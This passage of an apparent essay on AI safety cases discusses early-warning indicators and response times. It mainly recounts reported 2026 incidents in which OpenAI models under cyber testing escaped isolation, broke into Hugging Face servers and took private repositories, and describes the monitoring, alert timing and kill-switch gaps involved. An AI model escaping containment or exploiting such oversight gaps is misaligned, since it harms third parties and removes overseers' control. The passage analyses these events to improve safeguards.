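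With the monthly log, the hospitals can respond in about ten days at best. At ten times the normal rate, the fifth dangerous proposal arrives after nine days on average, and the pharmacist then needs time to act. Waiting for a death instead would take five years on average.

For severe harms, the developer therefore needs to measure something that happens earlier and more often than the harm. The 2021 definition of safety performance indicators covers both harms, such as collisions, and earlier events, such as one of a car's sensors failing to detect a pedestrian. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a developer that suspects its car is unacceptably dangerous must not wait for several fatal crashes before acting, and should respond to every incident, including near misses.

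An early sign is useful only if the developer can respond before the harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues' misuse safety case has a response period of one month. That may be short enough to stop a novice who needs nine months of help from an AI model, but it's too long to stop one who needs two weeks. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the copies. The bound then has to cover every attack method that people find during the period of the claim.

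### When isolation failed at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It relied on isolation to keep the tests safe, so the models weren't supposed to have internet access. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had no numerical safety case for these tests, so the incident isn't an example of one failing. But a safety case that put a low probability on such an attack could easily have depended on the same isolation.

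There had been signs that the isolation was not working. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach. According to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI's security team made some repairs after an outage and testing resumed, but the people leading that work did not know how significant the earlier activity was. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

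If a safety case assumes that a model can't reach the internet, a single instance of internet access refutes the assumption. One instance should have been enough to require a named person to stop the test.

OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. The tests also lacked the protections around its public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding the public version's instructions and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise the infrastructure around it. Evidence that the public product was safe therefore didn't show that a test without those protections was safe.

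Afterwards, OpenAI strengthened the isolation so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. People who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

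OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying the July activity. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this sort of behaviour, so the replay is weaker evidence about a different kind of incident.

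A new incident on 20 September tested the whole response. A model in training got limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

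OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The control doesn't depend on the model's own job, because the system that generates the output checks for permission first. But the instruction itself may take much longer to arrive. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity, and the responders then have another 30 minutes to decide. A safety case that relied on these arrangements would have to allow for about an hour of uncontrolled activity. Stopping within an hour would have been soon enough in the July incident, but Knight Capital lost its $460 million in 45 minutes.
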